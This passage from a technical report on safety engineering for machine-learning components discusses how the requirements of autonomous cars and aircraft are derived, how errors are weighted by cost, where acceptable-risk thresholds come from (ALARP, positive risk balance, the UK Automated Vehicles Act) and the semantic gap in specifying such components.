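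A system that learns by acting can pick up much of the domain knowledge *E* for itself. The delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained learned from experience how its movements changed its position and used its energy, so nobody had to write these facts into its controller. But the vehicle could just as well have learned to drive through the zones that damage its cargo as to avoid them. The people who wrote its rewards and its limit of 20 time steps supplied the requirements *R*.

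Jackson's model therefore places the requirement outside the component, but it does not determine who has to write it. One engineer could state *R*, investigate *E*, derive *S* and then train the network if she knew about both brakes and networks.

### Equal errors can do unequal harm

If a component never made a mistake, its developers would have no need to know which mistakes matter. Real models do make mistakes, and the usual scores count them without weighing them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that misreads a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. Suppose that two models each look at 1,000 such signs:

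| The model reads the sign as | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 9 | 1 |
| 40 mph | 990 | 990 |
| 70 mph | 1 | 9 |

Both models are 99% accurate, but model B would send the car down a 40 mph road at 70 mph nine times as often as the other. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so compared with 40 mph, the car would need about three times the distance to stop at 70 mph and a little over half the distance at 30 mph.

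Which of these errors is worse also depends on the rest of the car and the traffic around it. If the car also checks a map of speed limits and ignores any sign that conflicts with it, both errors become nearly harmless. If a lorry is following closely and the car brakes sharply for a supposed 30 mph limit, the error that seemed safer may cause the crash. The classifier and its score are the same in each case. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require performance requirements to address the particular outputs that the system safety assessment has found to matter, and do not accept generic performance measures instead.

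The ML team may be the one to discover such errors, since nobody can know before training that a model will read 40 as 70 when a branch hides part of the first digit. Hawkins and colleagues accept this, and write that safety assessment "is not a mere top-down process". If the team finds behaviour that could contribute to a hazard and that nobody could have identified at the system level, it must write a requirement to prevent that behaviour. It can also turn an assumption it discovers, such as that the camera never drops out, into a requirement. Some industries call these derived safety requirements.

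In an aircraft example from Bloomfield and Rushby, designers add a fire suppression system to protect the electronics bay, and then have to ask what happens if that system fails. When aircraft engineers find a possible hazard during design, they report it to the systems engineers, who may agree and add a safety requirement. The whole set of requirements then needs validating again.

The ML team therefore receives an incomplete list of requirements, and some of the missing ones can come only from work on the component. This means safety engineers cannot simply write the requirements and leave ML developers to carry them out. But the team still needs outside information to tell which of its discoveries are about safety. Suppose the sign reader takes some 40s for 70s and confuses signs for castles with signs for museums. The two faults may look alike in the test results, but the first matters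 for safety because the car may drive too fast for the road, a hazard identified by analysing the car. The team might even discover a hazard that nobody had listed, for instance if the model takes a number on the back of a bus for a speed limit and the car brakes on a motorway, but it would still have to think about traffic to recognise the danger.

A derived requirement does not itself come from outside, but it becomes a *safety* requirement through its connection to one that does. The dependence on the map and on following traffic is another reason to set requirements outside the component's development, since the ML team does not control the rest of the car and another team may remove the map next year. In a small company, the same people may build the component and set its requirements, but someone still has to consider the whole vehicle.

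### Data do not fix the costs

Developers can account for unequal harm by scoring each kind of error by its severity and tuning the system to keep the expected harm low. A model can estimate the probabilities this calculation needs, but the severity scores have to come from outside it.

Suppose a car has to decide whether to brake. Let *p* be the probability that a pedestrian is in its path, given what the camera sees. The car can wrongly brake for nothing, a false positive that does harm *C*<sub>FP</sub>, or fail to brake for a pedestrian, a false negative that does harm *C*<sub>FN</sub>. For simplicity, we assume that correct decisions do no harm.

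- If the car brakes, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>.
- If it does not brake, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>.

Braking is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub> is less than *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Adding *p* × *C*<sub>FP</sub> to both sides gives *C*<sub>FP</sub> < *p* × (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>), and so the car should brake if

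*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

This threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a missed pedestrian is 10 times as bad as needless braking, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The table shows what the car should do when the model outputs a probability of 1%, with the harm from one needless stop set to 1.

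| A missed pedestrian is worse than a needless stop by a factor of | Threshold | Expected cost of braking | Expected cost of not braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Do not brake |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.10 | Do not brake |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 10 | Brake |

If the model's probabilities are right, about 100 of every 10,000 such moments involve a pedestrian. With a ratio of 10, the car hits or narrowly misses all 100 and never brakes needlessly. With a ratio of 1,000, it brakes for all 100 but also brakes needlessly about 9,900 times. The model and the images are the same in both cases. More training data could improve the estimate of 1%, but would not show whether the ratio should be 10 or 1,000.

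A team that picks the threshold with the most correct decisions is still choosing how to weigh the two kinds of error. It has used the first row of the table, where a missed pedestrian is no worse than a needless stop. SMIRK's developers had to settle the same trade-off when they wrote the formula for ranking their candidate models.

The rule uses a single ratio, which is a simplification because the harm from needless braking varies with the traffic behind. It also needs accurate probabilities, and their accuracy is difficult to check near a threshold of 0.001. If the probabilities are accurate, we expect only ten pedestrians among 10,000 images to which a model assigns that value, and by chance alone the number could easily be seven or thirteen.

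#### Models with the same score

Data can also leave open how a component should behave. Hawkins and colleagues note that many people see an ML component's requirements as implicit in its data, and that not having to spell them out is attractive. They accept this for ordinary cases but not for rare ones such as accidents, where few or no examples show what the component should do.

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test data. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their accuracy differed far more on pixelated versions of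 the images. To choose between them, a developer needs to know more than the standard test results, such as whether the camera will deliver pixelated images where the classifier will be used.

One remedy is to train several models and look for cases where they disagree. Two later studies, both from 2025 and cited in Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), suggest that this will miss many problems. Kim and others found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, and the larger and more accurate models often erred together even when different companies had built them. Goel and others found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. These findings may not apply to pedestrian detectors, which are not language models. They also do not contradict D'Amour's results, because models can share some weaknesses and differ in others.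 Comparing models can expose an underspecified requirement, but it cannot show that the requirement is complete, even when the models agree.

#### Can a component learn its specification?

Every supervised model takes part of its specification from labels, so the strict view that specifications never come from data is also wrong. The chapter *Gathering Requirements* describes a smartwatch that calls for help when its wearer falls. The specification for its learned part is to report a fall if the sensor readings resemble the falls in its training data, because nobody has a better definition of a fall in terms of accelerations.

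Developers can also use people's behaviour to estimate how bad they consider each error. If a careful driver starts to brake once the chance of a pedestrian reaches 1%, the rule above implies that she treats a missed pedestrian as 99 times as bad as a needless stop. With data from enough drivers, a team could estimate this ratio without anyone stating it. The team could also show people pairs of outcomes, ask which is worse, and estimate the severity of each outcome from their answers.

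Such methods do support the ML team's position in part, since they derive the number from a data set, but they leave two choices that the data cannot settle. The first is how to interpret the driver's behaviour. If she thought the chance was 10% when it was really 1%, her braking implies a ratio of 9, but a record of brake pedals and camera images doesn't show which chance she had in mind. The second is whether to copy her at all. Drivers might brake late because they are tired, so a carmaker has to decide which drivers to learn from and whether their habits are good enough for a machine.

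Labelling rules can also depend on safety reasoning from outside the component, though this is less obvious. Hawkins and colleagues consider a requirement to locate every pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Because a person is not a single point, labellers need a rule for which part of the body to mark, and the suggested rule is to mark the part closest to the road. A model can learn to apply this rule from thousands of examples, but the reason for it, that a car would hit the nearest foot or elbow first, came from someone who was thinking about the car.

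If the rule is wrong or missing, training will reproduce the mistake. Jackson describes a simple instance at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where an indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator responded to the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not to the valve's position. A label can record the wrong thing in the same way. In the smartwatch example, a wearer embarrassed by a fall may press the button that means "I'm fine". If the developers later use these responses as training data, they will teach the model that a real fall was a false alarm. The chapter proposes two buttons, one for "I did not fall" and one for "I do not need help right now". The designers would have to think of this themselves, because the recorded data do not distinguish the two cases.

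This argument, like Jackson's, places the requirement outside the model. The mathematics shows that somebody has to choose the cost ratio and write the labelling rule, but it does not show that this must be someone other than the ML developer. Many ML developers make such choices themselves.

### Acceptable risk, and checks with the same blind spot

The cost rule finds the best way to use a given model, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough to put the car on the road. If a missed pedestrian and a needless stop both became twice as harmful, the rule would set the same threshold even though the expected harm had doubled.

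Suppose two people agree on every measurement, including that self-driving cars would kill half as many people as the human drivers they replace. One wants to allow the cars because they save lives. The other objects because the victims may be different people, such as cyclists, who gain nothing from the cars and never agreed to the risk. More testing might change the figures but would not resolve this disagreement, because whether a risk is acceptable is, in this sense, a value judgement.

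When an acceptance criterion is factual, for example that the new system must be no worse than the old one, tests can show whether the system meets it. Someone still has to decide whether the old system is the right comparison, and whether "no worse" applies to each group of road users or only to the total, because tests cannot settle either question.

ML developers share in this judgement. Hawkins and colleagues observe that society has often left vague standards of tolerable risk for a qualified person, such as a driver or a doctor, to interpret on the spot. A driver who approaches a school in fog decides for herself what "driving safely" means there. When a model takes over the task, somebody has to interpret the standard during design. Hawkins and colleagues expect domain experts and ML developers to do this together, in several rounds, because neither group alone can tell what a given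 number would mean both on the road and in the model.

The developers cannot find omissions by using only the sources from which they built the component. Suppose a team splits one collection of images into training and test sets, and nobody in the collection uses a wheelchair, although 2% of pedestrians on the road do. The detector finds 98% of the pedestrians in the test set. If it misses every wheelchair user on the road, it still finds 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, of all pedestrians, and meets a requirement of 93%. If it finds every wheelchair user, the overall figure is about 98%. The test score is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the detector finds wheelchair users. A larger test set from the same collection would make the team more certain of the 98% but would still include no wheelchair users.

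To notice the gap, somebody has to compare the collection with something else, such as a list of the people who use the crossing. Borg and colleagues knew that SMIRK's tests included no girls because they had looked at the simulator's catalogue of human figures. They could not have learned this from the test results.

Even a check that never makes an error has this weakness. Tan calls a check sound if it correctly decides whether a product meets a formal condition, and he treats whether that condition captures the original requirement as a separate question. In his example, a generative AI system wrote the program that defines the geometry of an aircraft wing part, and the program passed all 23 automatic geometry checks at the first attempt. Later stress calculations gave favourable figures, but Tan did not count them as a pass because the evidence did not show that a finer calculation would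 give the same answer, a condition he had set before the run. He referred the matter to engineering judgement.

Tan led the study himself, so his criteria came from outside the AI system and the process that generated the design, but not from another organisation. The example shows that a check can be useful without an external body. This one was useful because the condition did not come from the generated program and nobody adjusted it after seeing the results.

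Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the safety frameworks they examined from AI companies and governments. These frameworks rely on tests such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and on adjusting the model when it fails. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They expect verification in critical systems to be independent, which can mean technical or organisational independence. For example, a separate guard that checks a model's outputs is technically independent, even if the same company builds both.

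The case for going outside the organisation therefore needs further premises. One is that a company that loses money with each month of delay may choose a convenient cost ratio, and its own safety engineers may find it hard to object. Another is that pedestrians who bear a risk may be entitled to a say in it that no internal team can give them. Both are plausible, but they are premises about companies and fairness that do not follow from the logic of requirements.

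An outside organisation also does not guarantee a different source. A regulator who tests the detector on the same public collection of images will miss the wheelchair users too. The language models with correlated errors came from different companies. Doctors in a hospital that develops its own diagnostic software may know about patients who are missing from the developers' data, even though they and the developers have the same employer.

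## Who supplies the requirements and decides how much risk is acceptable?

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by the York group that wrote AMLAS, explains how to build a safety case for a whole autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). A team that follows SACE works down to safety requirements for the system's parts, and can then use AMLAS for any part that relies on ML. The team can therefore use SACE to demonstrate what it would otherwise have to assume under A1.1. But SACE itself needs a definition of "sufficiently safe" from outside.

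The team first describes where and how the system will operate, then looks for hazardous scenarios. Each scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. For example, a car approaches a roundabout, a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right, and the car enters. The team then writes a "safe operating concept", which defines "sufficiently safe" and sets requirements for the behaviour of the whole system. If necessary, it also sets narrower operating conditions for use after a failure.

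A requirement in SACE shows why the definition has to come first. A self-driving car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Suppose both travel at 20 metres a second, and the car behind takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s², the gap must be about 18 metres. If that vehicle has better tyres and brakes at 10 m/s², the gap must be about 23 metres. We can calculate both distances, but somebody has to decide whether the car must allow for the better tyres.

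Hawkins and colleagues give several reasons why "sufficiently safe" is hard to define. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent non-autonomous one. Autonomy brings new risks, which somebody has to weigh against its benefits, and there are also legal and ethical questions. Hawkins and colleagues treat these issues as outside the scope of SACE, assume that an acceptable definition exists, and promise separate guidance on it. In York's two guides, the component's safety requirements therefore come from the system level, and the system's definition of "sufficiently safe" comes from somebody whom neither guide names.

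### What the main guides take as given

Other guides divide the work in similar ways. Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults, such as a broken sensor, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without any fault, such as when a working camera cannot see through fog. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) explains how two newer documents on AI and autonomy fit together. ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of an AI system that can support a safety claim, and UL 4600 helps an assessor judge whether the safety case for the whole vehicle is reasonably complete and well formed.

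In aviation, the *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out the agency's proposals for ML that assists or teams with a human crew. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. Britain's National Health Service has a supplement to AMLAS for manufacturers of medical products, *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*.

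| Guide | Input it expects | Who supplies it | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACE | A definition of "sufficiently safe" | Not specified; the definition has to reflect law, ethics and stakeholders' tolerance of risk | No |
| ISO 26262 | A description of the vehicle function and its surroundings | The carmaker, which then rates each hazard | In part: target rates for random hardware failures, but none for a model's mistakes |
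| ISO 21448 | The intended function, and acceptance criteria for the remaining risk | The developer, who has to justify the criteria | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements passed down from the vehicle | The engineers of the wider system | No |
| UL 4600 | A safety case that includes the developer's own account of acceptable risk | The developer | No |
| EASA proposals | Requirements from the safety assessment of the aircraft or system | The company that applies for approval | Not for the model; existing aviation rules set limits for the system |
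| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Requirements allocated to the ML part | The maker of the aircraft or system | As for EASA |
| Healthcare supplement to AMLAS | System safety requirements from an analysis of hazards to patients | The manufacturer, with clinicians | No |

The similar entries in the last column have different consequences. Aviation authorities set limits for aircraft systems long before anyone proposed using ML in them. On a large aeroplane, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. A new ML standard can omit the number because the aircraft's designers already have one. Developers of self-driving cars have no equivalent figure, so when a guide for cars leaves the threshold open, they usually have to choose it themselves.

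A research project for the US Federal Aviation Administration shows how the aviation limits affect a component. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, built safety arguments for neural networks that use camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centre line and where its nose is pointing. The autopilot uses these estimates to straighten the aircraft after touchdown. They argue that the safety argument has to connect the model's accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards of the aircraft, and that analysing the model in isolation cannot establish its safety. Engineers assign design assurance levels according to how serious a failure would be, and DAL A is the strictest. Paul and colleagues assumed this level to test their method on a demanding case. In a real project, the level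 would come from the safety assessment of the aircraft.

ISO 26262 sets a threshold for acceptable risk without stating a probability of death. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety-integrity level as the central element of classical safety standards, because it determines how much a safety function must reduce the risk and how rigorously engineers must develop it. Under ISO 26262, carmakers work out the level by rating each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (up to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and each point less lowers the level by one letter, down to A at 7. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. The committee that set this cut-off was judging how much risk is acceptable. The standard also defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's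 moral concepts, which engineers cannot derive from the design of a car.

The *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* gives the most detailed account of who should be involved. It says engineers and safety specialists are unlikely to identify the right hazards by themselves, so clinicians should take part before anyone starts on AMLAS. Clinicians know how patients move through a hospital and can judge whether the data and requirements make clinical sense. But the guidance does not say who decides how many missed diagnoses are tolerable. It recommends only that manufacturers justify the balance they choose between missed illness and false alarms for each clinical use.

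ED-324 is still a draft. EUROCAE opened it for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and in the same month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it as under development, and EUROCAE's page for the working group lists it as a draft with a target date of 30 June 2026. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information for it in June 2027.

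### Four principles for setting a limit

When no authority has set a number, developers usually start from one of four principles.

The British rule for acceptable risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a second camera costs £200 a car, or £20 million for 100,000 cars, and would prevent five deaths during the cars' lifetime, which is £4 million for each death prevented. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the camera costs twice its benefit. Twice is probably not "grossly" more, so the carmaker should fit it. At £2,000 a car, the cost would be 20 times the benefit, and the carmaker could reasonably leave the camera out. Somebody has to decide where between those two ratios the cost becomes grossly more than the benefit.

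ALARP by itself could also allow a very dangerous product if it were expensive to improve. British regulators therefore combine it with an upper limit on risk that applies whatever the cost. For members of the public, the Health and Safety Executive has used a limit of a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. According to *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a consultant at the British security company NCC Group, Britain's railways adopted ALARP in the 1990s, when they moved from prescriptive rules to safety cases.

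French railway engineers use the rule "at least as good as the existing system", under which a new signalling system, taken as a whole, must not be more dangerous than the one it replaces. Applying the rule requires good accident records for the old system. Because the comparison covers the whole system, one hazard can grow if another shrinks.

In 2017, a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving adopted a similar criterion called "positive risk balance". It requires automated driving to do less harm overall than human driving, rather than the same amount.

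"Minimum endogenous mortality" starts from an individual's risk of death. It requires that a new technical system not add noticeably to the lowest death rate of any age group, which in rich countries is that of older children. Railway engineers conventionally put this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems. Each system may then add a twentieth of the rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

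This can be worked through to a limit for a pedestrian detector. The last five values in the table are invented for the example.

| Assumption | Value | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest death rate of any age group | 2 in 10,000 a year | Railway convention |
| Technical systems that share the allowance | 20 | Railway convention |
| Systems that all self-driving cars together count as | 1 | A regulator |
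| Share of the cars' allowance given to missed pedestrians | Half | The car's safety engineers |
| Times a year that a person crosses in front of a self-driving car | 1,000 | A traffic survey |
| Crossings in which the person would be hit unless the car brakes | 1 in 100 | Recordings of traffic |
| Collisions that kill the pedestrian | 1 in 10 | Crash statistics for the speed of the road |

We also assume that the car has no driver or second sensor to help, so it hits every pedestrian the detector misses. Let *m* be the probability that the detector misses a person for whom the car has to brake. The yearly risk of death to one person is then 1,000 × 1/100 × *m* × 1/10, which equals *m*. The allowance is half of 1 in 100,000, so *m* must not exceed 1 in 200,000.

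The result is very sensitive to the later rows. Someone who works beside a busy junction and crosses 5,000 times a year would need a detector that misses no more than one person in a million. If the car also had a radar that caught 99 of every 100 pedestrians the camera missed, whatever the reason for the miss, the camera's limit would relax to 1 in 2,000. A team that chose a death rate half the conventional one would halve every limit.

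The assumptions also differ in kind. A traffic survey can correct the number of crossings, and engineers can change the share for missed pedestrians when they redesign the car. But the rule that a person should accept one twentieth of a child's risk of death from each new technology is a convention, which no survey can establish. A carmaker that adopts it is still making a choice about other people's safety.

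### A criterion set in public

Britain has made this choice for self-driving vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles and use it in deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer with them than without them. The first aim is a version of "at least as good", with a selected group of drivers as the comparison, and the second is a positive risk balance.

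The wording took several years to settle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the consultation paper on the draft statement, tells the history. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
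- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everybody who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. In 2022 the Commissions therefore recommended that the government choose and publish a standard. An earlier government proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Some opponents thought this standard was too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

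In the draft of June 2026, ministers chose a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have let them set a higher one. They did so partly because nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and because a stricter British rule could delay vehicles that might save lives. The Department for Transport also points out that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

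The Department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has no large fleet of self-driving vehicles, so trials would be too small to give statistically significant results. Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Deaths and injuries also become known only after vehicles are in use, which is too late to help decide whether to authorise them.

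Nobody has separately measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers, and figures from other countries do not supply it. Research by the American company Waymo found that its driverless cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The Department for Transport takes this as evidence that current vehicles do better than an average driver, but warns that it comes from one operator in another country. It is weaker evidence of how the vehicles compare with careful and competent drivers.

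The draft therefore describes behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, predicting and responding to hazards, adapting to the weather, and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. Dutch officials are considering a similar approach, using as their model a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The Department for Transport expects that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. That expectation needs its own evidence, because a vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still make a rare mistake that no careful driver would make, such as failing to recognise a person in an unusual costume.

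The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), which expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027. The statement cannot take effect until Parliament approves it. In October, *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, a note from the technology trade association techUK, reported that the Department would now analyse the responses. techUK supports the standard and the decision to avoid numerical targets, but wants further guidance on what the principles mean in practice.

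The United Nations has adopted almost the same words in its new regulation, which requires an automated driving system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must also have a safety management system, submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and show that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The Department for Transport plans to check vehicles against the regulation during type approval, which comes before the British decision on authorisation.

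A UN vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a UN Regulation, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into effect through their national rules (UNECE, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The UN Regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text on 28 July under the provisional number 185, and it will count as adopted unless enough of the countries concerned object within six months. The British government expects it to take effect early in 2027.

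Neither document contains a figure that the developers of a pedestrian detector can use. A carmaker has to decide that a careful driver would stop for somebody on a crossing, work out how far away the car must start to brake, and assign part of the task to the camera. Parliament and the UN set the standard, but the company's engineers derive the 50-metre figure from it, so an assessor who wants to check that figure has to follow every step of their reasoning.

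### Who bears the risk, and what gets measured

A comparison of totals can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 60 car occupants, 30 pedestrians and 10 cyclists a year, and self-driving cars would kill 20 occupants, 30 pedestrians and 20 cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, so the new cars would meet both the "at least as good" and "positive risk balance" criteria. But deaths would fall only among car occupants, and twice as many cyclists would die.

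| Road users | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 20 |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 30 |
| Cyclists | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The other two principles do only a little better. Minimum endogenous mortality limits the risk to each person, so it would protect a cyclist whose risk rose above the limit, but below the limit it permits any distribution of risk, however unequal. Under ALARP, preventing a death is equally valuable whoever would have died, which is fair in one sense, but the carmaker can spend its money wherever deaths are cheapest to prevent.

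RoSPA, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, warned the British government that overall comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues mention the alternative of judging a car's performance in specific scenarios, which helps to spread the risk fairly. The British draft goes some way towards this, as its sixth principle requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The doubling for cyclists in the example would presumably breach that principle, but the draft does not define "disproportionate", and an increase of a tenth would be harder to judge. Clinch and Chamberlayne also dispute the wording of the seventh principle in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, an article about their law firm's reply to the consultation. They object that being "considerate around" vulnerable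 people sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard itself.

A broad goal may also shrink to whatever is easiest to measure. NCC Group gives the example of California, where companies that test self-driving cars report how often a human has had to take over. These reports have become an unofficial ranking of the companies. But the number depends on where a company tests, when it tells its staff to intervene and how much risk it will tolerate, so a company can improve its score by testing on easier roads. The essay also cites Philip Koopman, an engineer and longtime critic of such figures, who argues that a car could be safer than people on average and still make catastrophic mistakes that no competent person would make.

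NCC Group had urged the government not to use human drivers as the main benchmark. Part of its objection is statistical, and the draft avoids that part at authorisation by testing behaviour. The objection applies more to the yearly review of the whole fleet, where the government will have to compare outcomes. The behavioural principles are also open to objection, because the Department for Transport looked for behaviours "that can be tested". Careful drivers sometimes recognise a danger that no tester has thought of, but it is harder to test whether a car will do that than whether it brakes smoothly.

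### Should the method contain the threshold?

Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, raised the matter directly in KANBrief's *Safety in AI systems* (2022). They value AMLAS as a practical way to structure an argument, but complain that it does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system. They describe a proposal from a German research project, ExamAI, with two independent lines of argument:

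- The developers have reduced the risk as far as practicable, by choosing the most effective combination of measures and carrying them out as well as possible, with costs and benefits taken into account.
- Quantitative evidence shows that the resulting reduction is in fact enough.

The first line is close to ALARP, whose main weakness is that a developer can take every affordable measure and still have a dangerous product. The second line would reveal this. A developer who meets the threshold but has left out a cheap second camera would fail on the first line. For the detector in the worked example, the team would have to justify its choice of sensors and training methods, and also show that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 200,000. The proposal makes the need for a threshold explicit but gives no source for the 1 in 200,000, so the developers still have to obtain one.

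Wolny and colleagues, including Adler, report that Kläs and others later found a further problem when they applied AMLAS. The claim that a component is sufficiently safe rests on claims that the data are sufficiently good and the model is sufficiently correct. These two claims cannot be judged separately, because how good the data must be depends on how well the model has to perform. Two teams could each call their own part "sufficient" while the whole fell short. A numerical target for the top claim would help, because the teams could divide it between them, as the worked example did with the allowance for missed pedestrians.

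There are still good reasons to keep such a number out of the method. People use AMLAS for sepsis treatment, wildfire detection and cars, and no single limit would suit all three. Engineers at a university have no authority to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear. If a parliament changes how much risk it accepts, the method doesn't have to change. Developers also tend to copy any figure they find in guidance, as SMIRK's team did with the 93% that AMLAS gave only as an example. Adler and Kläs themselves recommend in KANBrief that regulators concentrate on the claims at the top of the argument, since detailed rules lower down may not fit every product and can cause needless expense.

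This division of labour works only if somebody sets the limit, which the law does not guarantee. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must judge the remaining risk acceptable, so the provider chooses the threshold as well as the evidence. Wolny and colleagues find no structured argument in the Act, or in the EU's new rules on machinery, for why a product that meets their requirements would be safe. A team using SACE can at least make the choice of threshold visible, because the method's top-level diagram has a place for an argument that the definition of "sufficiently safe" is acceptable. The team could record there who chose the limit, whom they consulted and which groups bear the risk. Hawkins and colleagues supply patterns for many other parts of the diagram, but leave that argument for each team to write.

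## How is a system requirement turned into one that a model can be tested against?

To test a model against the requirement that a car must find pedestrians from 50 metres away, the ML team needs a quantity it can measure on labelled images, a pass mark for that quantity, and a description of the images. Each more exact rewrite of a requirement can lose part of its purpose, as happened with the need to brake in the A320. For conventional software, the last rewrite produces code that a person can read, but for an ML component it produces a score and a collection of examples.

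### The semantic gap

Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Drivers know that they must not hit someone who is pushing a bicycle, sitting on the kerb or crossing in a wheelchair, and that they need not brake for a figure on a poster. Few could write a rule that covers all these cases. The position paper *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* uses "pedestrian" as its example of a hard-to-specify concept, and proposes a benchmark of such concepts to help developers find gaps in their data.

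Labelled images take the place of a written rule, but the people who label them still need some idea of what a pedestrian is. Their ideas differ, and one person's idea can change. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment by Kulesza and others in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels were only 81% consistent with their first.

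Shahbeigi and Hawkins surveyed research on safety requirements for ML and sorted the difficulties into six groups: specification, variable operating conditions, traceability, data requirements, safety metrics, and new demands such as explainable decisions. One difficulty can cause another. For example, a vague concept leads to inconsistent labels, and a model trained on inconsistent labels may fail in unfamiliar weather.

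Shahbeigi and Hawkins found the fewest solutions for traceability, the ability to follow a requirement from the whole system down to the model and back. One published method links the levels in a matrix but leaves out the reasons for the links. They prefer "satisfaction arguments", which explain why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the one above it. They also conclude that neither AMLAS nor SACE gives detailed guidance on how to write or judge ML safety requirements. This criticism has some credibility because Hawkins is the lead author of both guides.

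Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, look at the same problem from the side of the safety argument. They analyse why arguments about AI-based systems are so uncertain, and identify extensions to conventional methods that might bring such systems closer to the integrity of conventional ones. The "4+1" principles of software safety help to locate the gaps:

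| Principle | Conventional software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Address the contribution to hazards | Engineers analyse how each specified function could fail | The same error, such as a missed speed limit sign, does little harm on an empty road and may kill on a busy one |
| 2. Preserve the intent | Reviewers compare each detailed requirement with the one above it | Part of the detailed specification exists only as labelled examples |
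| 3. Satisfy the requirements, and show it | Tests check the code against a stated behaviour | Tests produce average scores, and high recall does not by itself mean safe operation |
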